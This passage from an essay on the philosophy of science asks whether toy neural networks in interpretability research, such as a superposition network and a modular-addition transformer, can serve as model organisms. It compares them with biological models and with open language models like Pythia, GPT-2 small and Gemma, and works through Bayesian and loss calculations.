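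The rough similarity has to involve the mechanism in question. Hodgkin and Huxley's explanation relied on sodium and potassium ions, so a frog nerve that shared the squid's mechanism should respond to them similarly. The fact that squid and frogs both have nerves would have been much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, and so is the fact that two networks are both transformers.

Superposition is a better candidate. The detailed finding is that it occurs in a toy network when features are sparse, and the rough similarity is that single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Together, they make superposition in language models more likely than either does alone. But a neuron could also respond to unrelated things if the network had a dimension for every feature and represented the features along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

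Hodgkin and Huxley had better evidence, because earlier experimenters had changed the concentrations and observed the effects. An interpretability researcher could do a similar experiment by training networks of many sizes, making one feature rarer in the training data each time, and checking whether its representation changes as it does in the toy network. If it did across the whole range, she would have good circumstantial evidence for a common mechanism. She still couldn't expect to find a pentagon in a large network, just as Hodgkin and Huxley didn't expect every nerve to have the squid's values.

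A suitable rough similarity is harder to find for the addition network. A language model's ability to add is poor evidence that it uses circles, because even small networks can add in many ways.

### Shared ancestry

The colossal squid weighs around half a ton and lives so deep in the ocean that nobody has measured its metabolism. Levy and Currie describe how two biologists, Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel, estimated it in 2010 from smaller, more accessible squid in the same family. Rosa and Seibel concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and that it probably floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it. The inference relies on common ancestry. If the living relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid probably inherited it.

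Morgan's inference from flies to cats follows the same pattern, but between much more distantly related animals. It is still reasonable because so much of an organism's development and physiology depends on heredity, and the more that depends on a mechanism, the less likely evolution is to have changed it. The right class to generalize to also depends on the finding. A referee suggested to Levy and Currie that much of the work on flies might extend to organisms with chromosomes, not just to those that reproduce sexually.

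Ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect similar mechanisms before they have compared any. Philosophers such as Elliott Sober have asked why we should assume that similar things have a common cause, given how complicated the world is. Biologists can answer that parents pass on their traits to offspring with high fidelity. Levy and Currie therefore hold that this type of inference is special to biology. In a note they soften this to "nearly unique", because researchers have applied the same techniques to languages and other things people hand down.

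A toy network shares no ancestor with a language model, which is a serious problem for comparing toy networks to model organisms. Levy and Currie think that the standard use of model organisms is best understood as inference from shared ancestry, often supported by circumstantial evidence. If they are right, calling a toy network a model organism implies that it has the main support for generalizing from flies and mice, which it lacks. Toy networks could still be specimens of a wider class, but generalizations from them would be only as strong as the circumstantial evidence.

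Without shared ancestry, researchers also lack a rough scale of relatedness. A biologist who knows nothing else about a trait will expect a chimpanzee to be a better guide to humans than a fly. No family tree shows whether a one-layer transformer that adds numbers or a two-layer transformer that completes children's stories is closer to a chatbot. A common training rule or similar training data might substitute for ancestry, but researchers who rely on either have to show that it keeps mechanisms alike.

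Biologists sometimes face the same difficulty. Bacteria can pass genes to unrelated bacteria as well as to their offspring, so a trait's history may not follow the family tree of the species that carries it. Some microbiologists therefore doubt that results from *E. coli* extend to single-celled organisms in general.

### How much one member can show

A made-up example shows why membership of a class is not enough. Take a large class of networks and a property that each member either has or lacks. The researcher doesn't know what share of the class has it, and she describes her uncertainty by a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions. The curve Beta($a$, $a$) is symmetrical, so its mean is one half for every value of $a$. Before she has examined any network, then, the probability that a given one has the property is 0.5. If she draws $n$ members at random and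 all of them have it, the probability that the next one does is

$$P = \frac{a+n}{2a+n}$$

| What she believes about the class | Distribution | After one member with the property | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is nearly uniform | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Every share is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| It is mixed | Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Under Beta(0.1, 0.1), there is about an 81% chance that the share is below a tenth or above nine-tenths. She expects nearly all the networks to have the property or nearly none of them, and a single network is enough to suggest which. Under Beta(10, 10), there is over a 90% chance that the share is between 0.3 and 0.7. Since she already expects a mixture, one more network with the property barely changes her estimate, and she would need a hundred in a row for it to reach 0.92.

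In all three cases, she observes the same thing and the next network belongs to the class. The results differ because her knowledge of how uniform the class is differs. Levy and Currie wouldn't call this calculation an extrapolation, because they don't use that word for estimates of how common something is in a class. But it shows why they insist on evidence that a specimen is representative. Circumstantial evidence and ancestry are ways to learn that one is in the top row of the table and not the bottom one.

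Cancer tests in rats, mice and hamsters provide a real example. In *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992), a chemical that caused cancer in one of these species did so in a second about 75% of the time. How informative a positive test is depends on how many of the chemicals caused cancer in each species. If half did, one positive test would raise the probability for the next species from 0.5 to 0.75, which is between the top two rows. The three species are closely related, and the experimenters tested them under similar conditions.

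The calculation also wrongly assumes that the toy network and its target are interchangeable random draws from one class. The researcher chose the toy network because it was small and simple, and these are the respects in which it differs most from a language model.

She can't fix this by training the toy network again. Interpretability researchers often repeat a run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights, to rule out a fluke. That is good practice, but the new networks still belong to the toy subclass. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that large networks have the property exactly as often as toy ones do, and that otherwise the toy networks are no guide and the probability that a large network has the property stays at one half. Even if she trains thousands of toy networks from different seeds and they all have the property, the probability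 that a large network has it is only $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. To raise it further, she needs evidence about the one-in-five figure.

Biologists deal with this by using a variety of species. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes early experiments in which feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries. Other researchers got the same result in several other species, though not in rats or dogs. A result that holds in many species probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one. The equivalent for networks is to vary the architecture, task and size, because changing only the seed is more like testing another animal of the same species.

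### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

"Extrapolation" can mean two different things. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in a 2008 book, defines it as carrying a causal generalization from one context to another when we can't presume that the two are alike. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that this definition covers both generalizing from a sample to its population and generalizing to a different population, and that these may need different tools. An inference from a toy network trained with one random seed to the same network trained with another is the first kind. An inference from the toy network to a language model is the second kind, as is Steel's main example, which concerns the poison aflatoxin.

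Aflatoxins come from moulds that grow on crops in warm, humid regions. They cause liver cancer in rats, and people who eat them get liver cancer more often than others. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether the toxin is the cause in humans. The animal evidence is mixed, because aflatoxin doesn't give mice cancer. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) describes one study in which mice developed no tumours from feed with as much as 150,000 parts per billion of the toxin.

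Rats and mice are equally related to humans because both descend from the same early rodents, so kinship can't determine which is the better guide to human biology. Kinship can even be misleading. Rainbow trout are much more distant from us than mice are, but 8 parts per billion of aflatoxin gave 70% of them liver tumours within a year. Trout livers, like human ones, have very little of the enzyme activity that protects mice.

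That activity explains the difference. Aflatoxin is harmless to DNA until liver enzymes convert it into a reactive form, which can bind to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can neutralize the reactive form by attaching a small molecule called glutathione to it. According to Eaton and colleagues, mouse liver makes the reactive form nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver. But mouse liver also neutralizes it about 50 times as fast as rat liver, and human liver hardly neutralizes it at all. The amount of toxin bound to DNA in mice was 1.2% of the amount in rats, even though comparing only how fast each liver makes the reactive form would suggest that mice are the most vulnerable of the three.

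Experiments with altered mice support this explanation. When researchers removed the gene for the mouse's main protective enzyme, the toxin damaged 112 times as many sites on the animals' DNA. Rats have a counterpart of that gene, and its protein is 91% identical to the mouse's. Their livers normally make little use of it, but certain antioxidants can switch it on, and rats that receive them resist the tumours. So a biologist couldn't have predicted which species would get cancer just from knowing that both had inherited the gene.

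Steel calls this way of comparing species comparative process tracing. A researcher first works out the steps of a process in the model, then compares the model and target at the steps where important differences are most likely. Trott, a writer interested in research on language models, explains the problem this method is meant to solve in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. To know that a rat is a good model for humans, we seem to need to know how aflatoxin acts in humans, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. He argues that we can escape it because we don't need to know the whole process in humans. For example, researchers can compare how human and rodent liver cells process the toxin without giving it to anyone.

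Such a comparison can go wrong in its details. Trott recounts that Steel cited evidence that rats form fewer of these attachments to DNA than humans do, which suggested that the effect in rats was a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott noticed that this evidence compared living rats with human cells in a dish. Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, later gave the toxin to cultured liver cells from all three species. The review *Aflatoxin B1* reports that the rat cells had the most DNA damage. The effect in rats may therefore not be a lower bound for humans, although the rat is still a better guide than the mouse.

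Levy and Currie equate Steel's method with checking the target directly. That seems hasty, because his method is for cases in which researchers can check only part of the target and must infer the rest from the model. Interpretability has many such cases, because a researcher may be able to examine any part of a language model but can't trace everything it does.

For addition, she might look at a late step, the cosine and sine of the summed angle, because everything that determines the toy network's answer passes through them. If she finds that angle in a language model, and changing it changes the answer as trigonometry predicts, she can explain how the model gets from the angle to the answer without tracing how it arrived at the angle. To choose such steps well, she has to know where small and large networks tend to differ. Toxicologists knew to look at metabolism because it often determines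 whether a chemical causes cancer, but interpretability researchers have much less experience of this kind.

Steel's method supports the conclusion that a cause has its effect in the target, but Russo points out that different mechanisms can produce the same effect. This matters more for neural networks than for aflatoxin. A public health official may be satisfied to learn that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but an interpretability researcher usually wants to know the mechanism, so the late step in the addition example would leave half of her question unanswered.

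Results from a model can be misleading even when its parts closely match those of the target. Before the first human trial of the drug TGN1412, its developers tested it on monkeys because the part of the receptor it binds to is identical in monkeys and humans. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts that six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in the monkeys, and suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. This was probably because a type of human immune cell carries the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cell doesn't. The monkey tests had correctly shown the drug's effect on the receptor, but in humans the drug also set off another mechanism. Similarly, a circuit from a toy network might appear intact in a language model but affect the output differently because other circuits respond to it.

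Negative results need the same care. Compactin, the first statin, barely lowered cholesterol in rats, and the company that had discovered it nearly abandoned it. Akira Endo, who led the work, found that rats compensate by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. Compactin then worked in dogs and monkeys. Likewise, a researcher who fails to find a mechanism in a toy network should find out what prevented it from forming there before concluding that large networks don't have it.

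## Ankeny and Leonelli on representational scope, target and research community

Every animal shares ancestors with humans, but biologists treat only a handful of species as model organisms, so shared ancestry can't be what distinguishes them. Ankeny and Leonelli look instead at how scientists develop and use an organism. If researchers can turn an organism into a model through their own work, perhaps they can do the same with a neural network, which has no ancestors.

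Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) argue in *What’s so special about model organisms?* that most laboratory organisms are not model organisms. Guinea pigs helped researchers discover vitamin C because, unlike pigeons, they develop a disease like scurvy on certain diets. The biologist Scott Gilbert studies shell development in red-eared terrapins because they turn soft tissue into bone, even though he calls them a "horrible system to use" for anyone who wants a steady supply of research material. Each animal suited a particular question and didn't need to suit others. Ankeny and Leonelli consider work on such experimental organisms just as important as work on model organisms. They object only to calling both "model organisms", because the term implies commitments that most research on animals and plants doesn't share.

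### Scope and target

Representational scope is how far researchers project results from the organism they study onto other organisms. The representational target is the phenomenon or phenomena they use the organism to study. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi examined frogs' lungs, which are simpler than a mammal's but have a similar basic structure. In Ankeny and Leonelli's terms, respiration was the target and mammals were the scope. The representational target therefore differs from the target system, which here would be a particular mammal whose breathing someone wants to understand.

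The scope can be narrow. Biologists learn about turtles from Gilbert's terrapins, and those who study reproduction in tammar wallabies hope to learn about kangaroos and other marsupials. The scope can also be very wide. Researchers working on the roundworm *C. elegans* identified key genes that control programmed cell death, by which an organism disposes of its own cells. Others then found corresponding genes in humans, and the basic features of the process are similar in animals and plants.

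Ankeny and Leonelli treat scope as something researchers attribute to an organism, often before they have much evidence for it. They describe these attributions as resting on a kind of promissory note. The early worm researchers persuaded one another that the worm would be a good model when they knew little about how many of its genes other animals shared. Attributing a wide scope to an organism means making a claim about other organisms, and that claim may turn out to be false.

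Model organisms have both a wide scope and a wide target. Biologists use the fruit fly to study genetics, development, physiology and evolution, and they expect many of the results to hold in distant species. Dogs have a narrower use. Their long generation time makes genetic research difficult, but this does not matter to researchers who study only their behaviour. Target distinguishes model organisms from other experimental organisms better than scope does, because experimental organisms can also have a wide scope for some research questions.

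The wide target reflects a commitment to understanding the whole organism. Researchers hope to combine what they learn about its genes, growth and physiology into one account that can serve as a reference point for comparing species. Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish developing an organism as a resource from using it in an experiment, in reply to the objection that any single laboratory still works on one small part of the animal. A laboratory may study only the worm's nerves, but it draws on strains and data that many other laboratories prepared for many purposes, and adds its own results to them. Ankeny and Leonelli also admit that for some scientists the whole organism may be an ideal they seldom think about, or just a useful phrase for grant applications.

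### What a repertoire contains

An organism with such a wide target needs a lot of support. In their 2020 book, *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli call this support a repertoire, by which they mean the material, social and institutional conditions that allow a way of doing research to continue after the first project ends.

One part is a uniform standard strain, which biologists often call the "wild type" although it is a laboratory product. Stock centres keep these strains and send them out on request. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory was sending flies to other laboratories in the 1920s, and a formal centre has supplied *C. elegans* since 1978. Databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect results and label them with agreed terms, so a newcomer can find what is known about a gene without reading the entire literature or knowing the right people.

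These services depend on researchers' willingness to share. People who study the plant *Arabidopsis* call their rule "share and survive", and they expect one another to contribute seeds, data and techniques, often before publication, in return for access to everyone else's. "Worm people", who study worms, hold their own conferences. Scientists who work on pigeons have no comparable community and instead attend meetings on behaviour or the brain.

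Sharing in turn depends on long-term funding. In the 1990s some *Drosophila* stock centres closed for lack of money. After fly researchers lobbied for help, the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health jointly supported one of the centres, which also began to charge its users. Ankeny and Leonelli use such cases to argue that the parts of a repertoire work only in combination; a database of strains, for example, is of little use if nobody can obtain them.

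Although the mouse is the most common model organism in research on human disease, Ankeny and Leonelli conclude that it lacks many features of the repertoire. Companies have sold laboratory mice for nearly a century, commercial interests restrict data sharing, and mouse researchers have no unified community. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't produce the rest of the repertoire. Ankeny and Leonelli see a continuum between experimental and model organisms, so the mouse can still count as an imperfect model organism.

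### Why descent and likeness are not enough

*Arabidopsis* is Ankeny and Leonelli's best evidence that an organism becomes a model through practice. The botanist Friedrich Laibach began collecting its natural variants in Frankfurt in the late 1930s. He valued its short life cycle and simple genetics. Gerald Röbbelen later promoted it as the "botanical *Drosophila*" and started a newsletter for the few people who worked on it. Most biologists ignored the plant. Funders preferred crops, and chemicals that easily produced mutations in other species had little effect on *Arabidopsis*.

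In 1986 researchers found that they could insert genes into *Arabidopsis* by spraying it with a modified bacterium. The plant's supporters also told animal geneticists that plant research offered less competition and a chance to organise a field afresh. The National Science Foundation funded the research generously, and other governments followed so as not to be left behind. By 2000 an international group had sequenced the whole genome, the first for any plant. The plant's ancestry and physical makeup were the same in 2000 as in 1965, when hardly anyone wanted to study it.

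Biology still mattered in this story. The bacterium could deliver genes because of how the plant's cells respond to it, which lobbying could not have changed. But the story also shows that a suitable organism may remain obscure for decades until people build techniques and institutions around it. Ankeny and Leonelli say that model organisms did not become popular by being the best materials in any objective sense. Some are even unusual members of their groups. Many genes of the fruit fly and *C. elegans* differ greatly in sequence from their mammalian counterparts.

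Ankeny and Leonelli agree with Levy and Currie, however, that an assumption of shared ancestry is essential to research on model organisms. They include evolutionary conservation, the persistence of genes and mechanisms over evolutionary time, among the commitments in the repertoire. They deny only that this assumption is sufficient, so on their account practice is needed in addition to descent. Shared databases and conferences alone therefore can't make up for a toy network's lack of shared ancestry.

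### Four candidates among neural networks

In 2011 Ankeny and Leonelli doubted that anyone could study a non-living thing, even metaphorically, in terms of its development, evolutionary history or genetic make-up. They suggested that this type of model might exist only in biology. Their book leaves open whether other sciences have models with a similarly wide scope and target. Neural networks do have a development of sorts, and Nanda and colleagues followed the addition circuit as it formed during training. But a network inherits no genome. The nearest counterpart to evolutionary conservation is the assumption that features and circuits are universal. This assumption still has to be confirmed, as early claims about the worm did, but biologists already had the theory of evolution to support theirs.

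With that reservation, we can apply the criteria to the two toy networks and to larger networks that outsiders are free to study. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model with about 124 million weights, roughly 550 times as many as the addition network. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023 so that people could study how language models change during training. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each.

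Gemma is Google's family of open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Google DeepMind published interpretability tools called Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024 and for Gemma 3 in 2025. These are mostly sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few candidate features. Researchers can look up such features in Gemma, GPT-2 small and some other networks on Neuronpedia, a public website.

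| Criterion | Superposition network | Addition transformer | GPT-2 small and Pythia | Gemma with Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Potentially wide, but its makers doubt that the details extend | Mainly small networks on similar tasks | Language models of similar design | Larger and more recent language models |
| Target | Superposition | Modular addition and grokking | Many abilities; in Pythia, also their development | Many abilities, including following instructions |
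| Whole system | Nearly complete account of a very simple system | Detailed account of a single ability | Mostly separate studies of particular circuits | Features from many layers, but no account of the whole |
| Standard strain | Shared recipe; researchers train their own copies | Shared task; training settings vary | Identical downloadable weights | Identical downloadable weights |
| Stock centre | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Public model repositories | Public model repositories |
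| Database | No established one | No established one | Partial, through Neuronpedia | More extensive, through Neuronpedia |
| Sharing | Open code | Open code | Open weights; Pythia's data and code are also open | Open weights and tools; private training data |
| Long-term funding | None specific to it | None specific to it | No guaranteed source | Depends on one company |

The toy networks differ most clearly from the others in the target row of the table. Researchers built the superposition network to study one phenomenon, and the addition transformer can do only one thing. In this respect they resemble experimental organisms. Their potentially wide scope doesn't change this, since Malpighi's frogs were experimental organisms and also stood for many other animals.

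The row for the whole system is less straightforward. Ankeny and Leonelli want a complete account of an organism because an animal's many processes affect one another. Researchers understand the addition transformer far more completely than GPT-2 small, but that does not necessarily make it a better example of studying the whole organism, because a network that only adds has few processes to connect. A close biological parallel is *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a tiny genome. Ankeny and Leonelli place it among organisms that take the advantages of a small genome to an extreme but have limited value for comparison because they lack so many higher-level processes.

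Some rows of the table also mean less for networks than for animals. A stock centre has to keep its flies alive, so its existence shows that a community has invested in them for years. Anyone can copy a network's weights in minutes, so their availability is weaker evidence of investment. The copies are also more alike than the animals in any laboratory strain, because everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same network. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it is as if all fly researchers studied a single fly. Researchers also need to test networks trained from other random seeds to check that a result isn't peculiar to one network.

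Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 wish list addresses this problem. They want a model organism for interpretability to be open, cheap to study and representative of other networks, with replicable training and versions from several random seeds. GPT-2 small and Pythia differ enough on these points to need separate columns.

| Wish | Two toy networks | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
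| Open | Yes | Weights, but not the training text | Weights, data and code | Weights, but not the training data |
| Cheap | Extremely | Yes | Yes, at the smaller sizes | Varies with size |
| Representative of current language models | Barely | Partly, but dated | Partly, but dated | Most of these candidates |
| Replicable training | Yes | Only approximately | Yes | No |
| Several seeds | Anyone can train more | One original; others have trained similar networks | Yes, at smaller sizes | No public set |

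Toy networks fulfil at least as many of the wishes as Pythia does. They fail badly only on representativeness, but any inference to a language model depends on it. Fulfilling the other wishes makes a network easier to study and the results easier to check.

Pythia comes closest to what a research community would design. In 2025 researchers added nine seeds at each of five small sizes, under the name PolyPythias. Pythia's history resembles that of the zebrafish, which biologists promoted as a model organism around 1990 after seeing what had worked for *C. elegans* and *Arabidopsis*. But Pythia and GPT-2 small learned only to predict text, while companies now also train their chatbots extensively to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Gemma is a better guide to such systems and has better tools. Like the mouse, however, it depends on a company that doesn't share everything, and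 outsiders can't repeat its training.

The mid-sized open models are therefore closer to model organisms than the toy networks are, but none of them has a full repertoire. The largest gap is that researchers have plenty of places to deposit their findings but no agreed way to combine them into an account of one network. A fly database can collect what biologists know about a gene because they agree on which gene is which. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can produce different lists of features, so researchers lack a set of feature names comparable to gene names.

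### Plausibility and truth

Suppose interpretability researchers built a full repertoire around one network. By the account in Ankeny and Leonelli's book, that network would be a plausible model to the degree that researchers thought their peers would accept its use and found that it fitted their existing knowledge, questions and methods. Ankeny and Leonelli say explicitly that a model can be plausible before there is much evidence for it.

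The biologist Jessica Bolker objects to this standard in a 2022 review of the book. She argues that scientists choosing an organism want to know whether it is valid, meaning whether its biology matches that of the species they hope to learn about. The success of an inference depends on that match, "not just how well researchers believe" in it. She adds that some supposedly natural advantages, such as being easy to store, depend on the available equipment. A species that thrives in a marine laboratory with running seawater may be nearly useless elsewhere.

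Ankeny and Leonelli could accept most of this, because they also distinguish plausibility from evidence. They want to explain how scientists come to treat an organism as a good model, and widespread belief is part of that explanation even when the belief is false. But an interpretability researcher can't use that explanation to decide whether to trust a result, and on this point Bolker is right.

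A community's acceptance of a model can still be evidence that the model is good if its members would have rejected a poor one. Suppose half of all candidate networks are good guides to some type of mechanism, and researchers adopt 90% of the good ones. If they also adopt 80% of the bad ones because those are easy to train and familiar, learning that they adopted a network raises the probability that it is a good guide only from 0.50 to 0.53. If they instead test candidates against larger networks and adopt only 20% of the bad ones, the probability rises to 0.82.

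Mice usually avoid alcohol when they can have water, which makes them unpromising models of alcoholism. Ankeny and Leonelli describe the demanding conditions that the research community eventually set for using them. The animals must drink the alcohol themselves, reach a significant blood alcohol level, want alcohol for its effects rather than its taste or calories, and be willing to work for it. Each condition is based on a comparison with the human disorder, so meeting them is some evidence that the model is valid. The popularity of GPT-2 small is much weaker evidence, because researchers would probably have used it anyway, since it takes little compute to run and many tools support it.

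### What a community contributes to an inference

Levy and Currie require evidence that a specimen is representative, which leads to a similar objection. Stock centres and conferences are not such evidence, because many laboratories could share a strain and all be wrong about which other species it resembles.

Ankeny and Leonelli reply in their book that accounts like Levy and Currie's rely on a narrow, largely statistical idea of extrapolation and don't explain when and why scientists find an organism useful. The first objection seems misplaced, since Levy and Currie themselves distinguish extrapolation from statistical estimates. The second is fair, but Levy and Currie are asking what justifies an inference, and explaining why scientists find an organism useful doesn't answer that.

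A better reply is that communities produce the evidence that Levy and Currie require. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so a researcher who finds a circuit in the smallest model can look for it in the larger ones, knowing that different data didn't cause any change. If the circuit is also in the larger models, she has circumstantial evidence that it is common. She could not have afforded to train all those models herself. Sharing them lets her obtain evidence that justifies her inference and lets others discover if she was wrong, though it doesn't justify the inference by itself.

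### Stating what carries over

Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, agrees with Ankeny and Leonelli that model organisms represent other organisms, but argues that their account leaves out a step. Before researchers can justify an inference, they have to state exactly what they are inferring about the other organism. This requires a key, a rule that translates a property of the model into a property of the target. Similarly, a reader can use the legend on a treasure map to work out which spot the cross stands for, but has to find out separately whether any treasure is there.

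Ankeny and Leonelli use "key" for the whole repertoire, including background theory and institutions. Sartori calls this the broad key, and calls the specific translation rule the local key. The repertoire may provide reasons to believe a claim, but only after a local key has specified what the claim is.

Sometimes the local key is simple, as when a pharmacologist adjusts a drug dose for body weight. Sartori's harder example concerns how DNA folds inside a cell. In vertebrates, one protein is mainly responsible for marking the boundaries between folded regions. The fly's version of that protein appears at only 28% of such boundaries, and other proteins are probably more important there. Someone who applied the fly result to humans unchanged would be wrong. Sartori's key matches the set of fly proteins to the set of human proteins that does the same job, so the inference is about their shared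 function rather than the individual molecules.

Work on toy networks often lacks such a key. Suppose a researcher says that the addition transformer shows how language models add. She might mean only that some of their activations repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase, or that they place numbers on circles of some size, or that they also combine the angles by the same trigonometric identities. She can't mean that their numbers wrap round at 113, as the transformer's do. Finding repeating activations would support the first of her possible claims but would not show that the model uses them to add. The superposition network raises the same problem, because a claim that large networks store more features than they have dimensions needs different evidence from a claim that they arrange those features in regular shapes.

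Sartori also denies that model organisms generally represent more than other experimental organisms do. In a study of DNA folding, the fly has a narrow target, even though biologists use it to study many other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his position, scientists have to justify a model's accuracy case by case and can't infer it from the organism's general standing.

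Ankeny and Leonelli's distinction between developing an organism and using it offers a partial answer. The fly has a wide target as a resource, even though each study uses only a small part of that resource. But Sartori's point about justification still stands. The resources around Pythia make it easier to check many different claims, but confirming a claim about how language models represent numbers gives almost no support to a claim about how they store facts.

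## The toy network as a constructed model that is nevertheless trained

The superposition network comes with part of the translation rule that Sartori asks for, because its makers decided that each input would stand for one feature of a larger network. Volterra likewise decided that one letter in his equations would stand for the number of predatory fish. A fruit fly comes with no such rule, so the superposition network may be closer to Volterra's equations than to a fly, even though gradient descent trained it.

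The superposition network can be called a constructed model because Elhage and colleagues specified the features, their rarity, their importance and the loss. They also let active features take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and note that this choice was arbitrary and that other distributions would also have been natural. They could study the network so closely partly because its inputs are the true features, which gave them a list to check an interpretation against that nobody has for a language model.

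Elhage and colleagues also defend their toy network much as Volterra defended his equations. He took the match between his equations and events in the Adriatic as a reason to think he had found the cause. They write that their best validation is whether the toy networks' predictions agree with what researchers see in large networks. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of neurons that respond to unrelated things rises from the early layers to the later ones. Later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and these are rarer. This fits the toy networks, where superposition increases as features get rarer. The argument would be just as strong if the prediction came from a set of equations, because it doesn't depend on the toy networks being neural networks.

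### Beetles and yeast

Training a toy network by gradient descent doesn't rule out reading it as a constructed model. For Levy and Currie, that depends on how a scientist justifies the inference from model to target, so even a living thing can be a constructed model. In 1977 the biologist Michael Wade put populations of flour beetles under different selection regimes, some favouring successful groups and others successful individuals. In 2012 William Ratcliff's team selected yeast for larger size until it grew in clumps of many cells, which the team described as multicellular life evolving afresh. Wade didn't think his results applied especially to beetles or other insects, nor did Ratcliff's team think theirs applied especially to yeast. The beetles and the yeast stood in for populations that nobody could observe for long enough, or that had died out long ago.

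A note in Levy and Currie's paper suggests that we can tell which role an organism is playing by whether its peculiarities count against the result. Some biologists have argued that Ratcliff's result is less theoretically significant because peculiarities of yeast affected it. If Ratcliff's team had wanted to learn about yeast and its relatives, those peculiarities would have been part of what they were studying.

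The result of this test for toy networks depends on the research question. If a result from the superposition network turned out to be due to a quirk of gradient descent, a researcher looking for the best way to store rare features in a small space would have to discard it, but one studying what gradient descent does would keep it, since the quirk might affect large networks too. Choices about the network's design can matter in the same way. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated several of the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and found that the conditions for superposition look quite different when other functions replace ReLU. That is a problem for a general theory of storage, but it is useful to researchers who want to predict which networks will show superposition.

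### Two features in one dimension

The maker of the smallest superposition network can work out much about it without training anything. Two equally important features must share one hidden number. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when active takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature therefore has mean $p/2$ and mean square $p/3$.

One option is to keep the first feature and always guess the average for the second. The first feature costs nothing, and the expected squared error on the second is its variance:

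$$\frac{p}{3}-\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2=\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Another option is to store the features in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden number is then $x_1-x_2$. The network outputs this number for the first feature and its negative for the second, and ReLU replaces whichever is negative with zero. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, with values of 0.7 and 0.4, the hidden number is 0.3, so the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.4. The error on each feature always equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6 on average, there are two errors, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected cost is

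$$p^2\times 2\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{p^2}{3}$$

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of keeping one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The two costs are equal at $p = 4/7$. Below that, the features collide so seldom that storing both is cheaper.

The figure of 4/7 depends on the stipulations. If active features always had the value 1, the same reasoning would give losses of $p-p^2$ and $2p^2$, and the switch would come at 1/3. In the original version, lengthening both weights by the best amount raises the switch point slightly, from 0.571 to about 0.582. But there is a switch in every case, because for rare features the loss from dropping one is roughly proportional to $p$, while the loss from collisions is proportional to $p^2$. All of these results can be derived with pen and paper.

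### What training adds

The calculation compares two solutions, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds the one with lower loss, or whether other solutions exist. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for any pair of weights in the two-feature network without biases. He found a solution that Elhage and colleagues hadn't expected, in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. When the features are equally important, this solution also has a loss of $p/3-p^2/4$, so it becomes the best one when $p$ is above 4/7.

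McGrath also found that the loss sometimes has two separate minima, and that in some cases the worse one attracts training from a much wider range of starting points. It is easy to see how this happens with equally important features. If both weights, $a$ and $b$, are positive, no output is ever negative, so ReLU has no effect and the expected loss is

$$L=\frac{p}{3}\left[1+(1-a^2-b^2)^2\right]-\frac{p^2}{2}\,ab\,(2-a^2-b^2)$$

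Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is almost zero. Raising $b$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases it. The same applies to $a$ when $b$ is the larger weight. If the weights start out small and positive and the steps are small, neither weight can become negative, and the network always ends up averaging. At $p=0.1$, the loss is then about nine times as high as it would be if the network stored the features in opposite directions. Starting with two negative weights leads to the same outcome, so if the starting signs are random, at least half of runs end in the worse solution.

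So in the smallest case a mathematician can predict even the failures of training. Running gradient descent would only confirm the calculation, which supports the view that the toy network is a constructed model. But the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained have biases, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly, and nobody could do it by hand for hundreds of features.

Researchers also often filter what training produces. For one experiment with ten features and five hidden neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a thousand networks at each level of sparsity and displayed the one with the lowest loss. This approach uses gradient descent mainly as a tool for solving the problem the researcher has set. The best network shows which arrangement the loss favours, but a claim about what gradient descent tends to produce has to rest on all the trained networks. The filtering may not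 have mattered much in this case, since they report that the typical network often resembled the best one.

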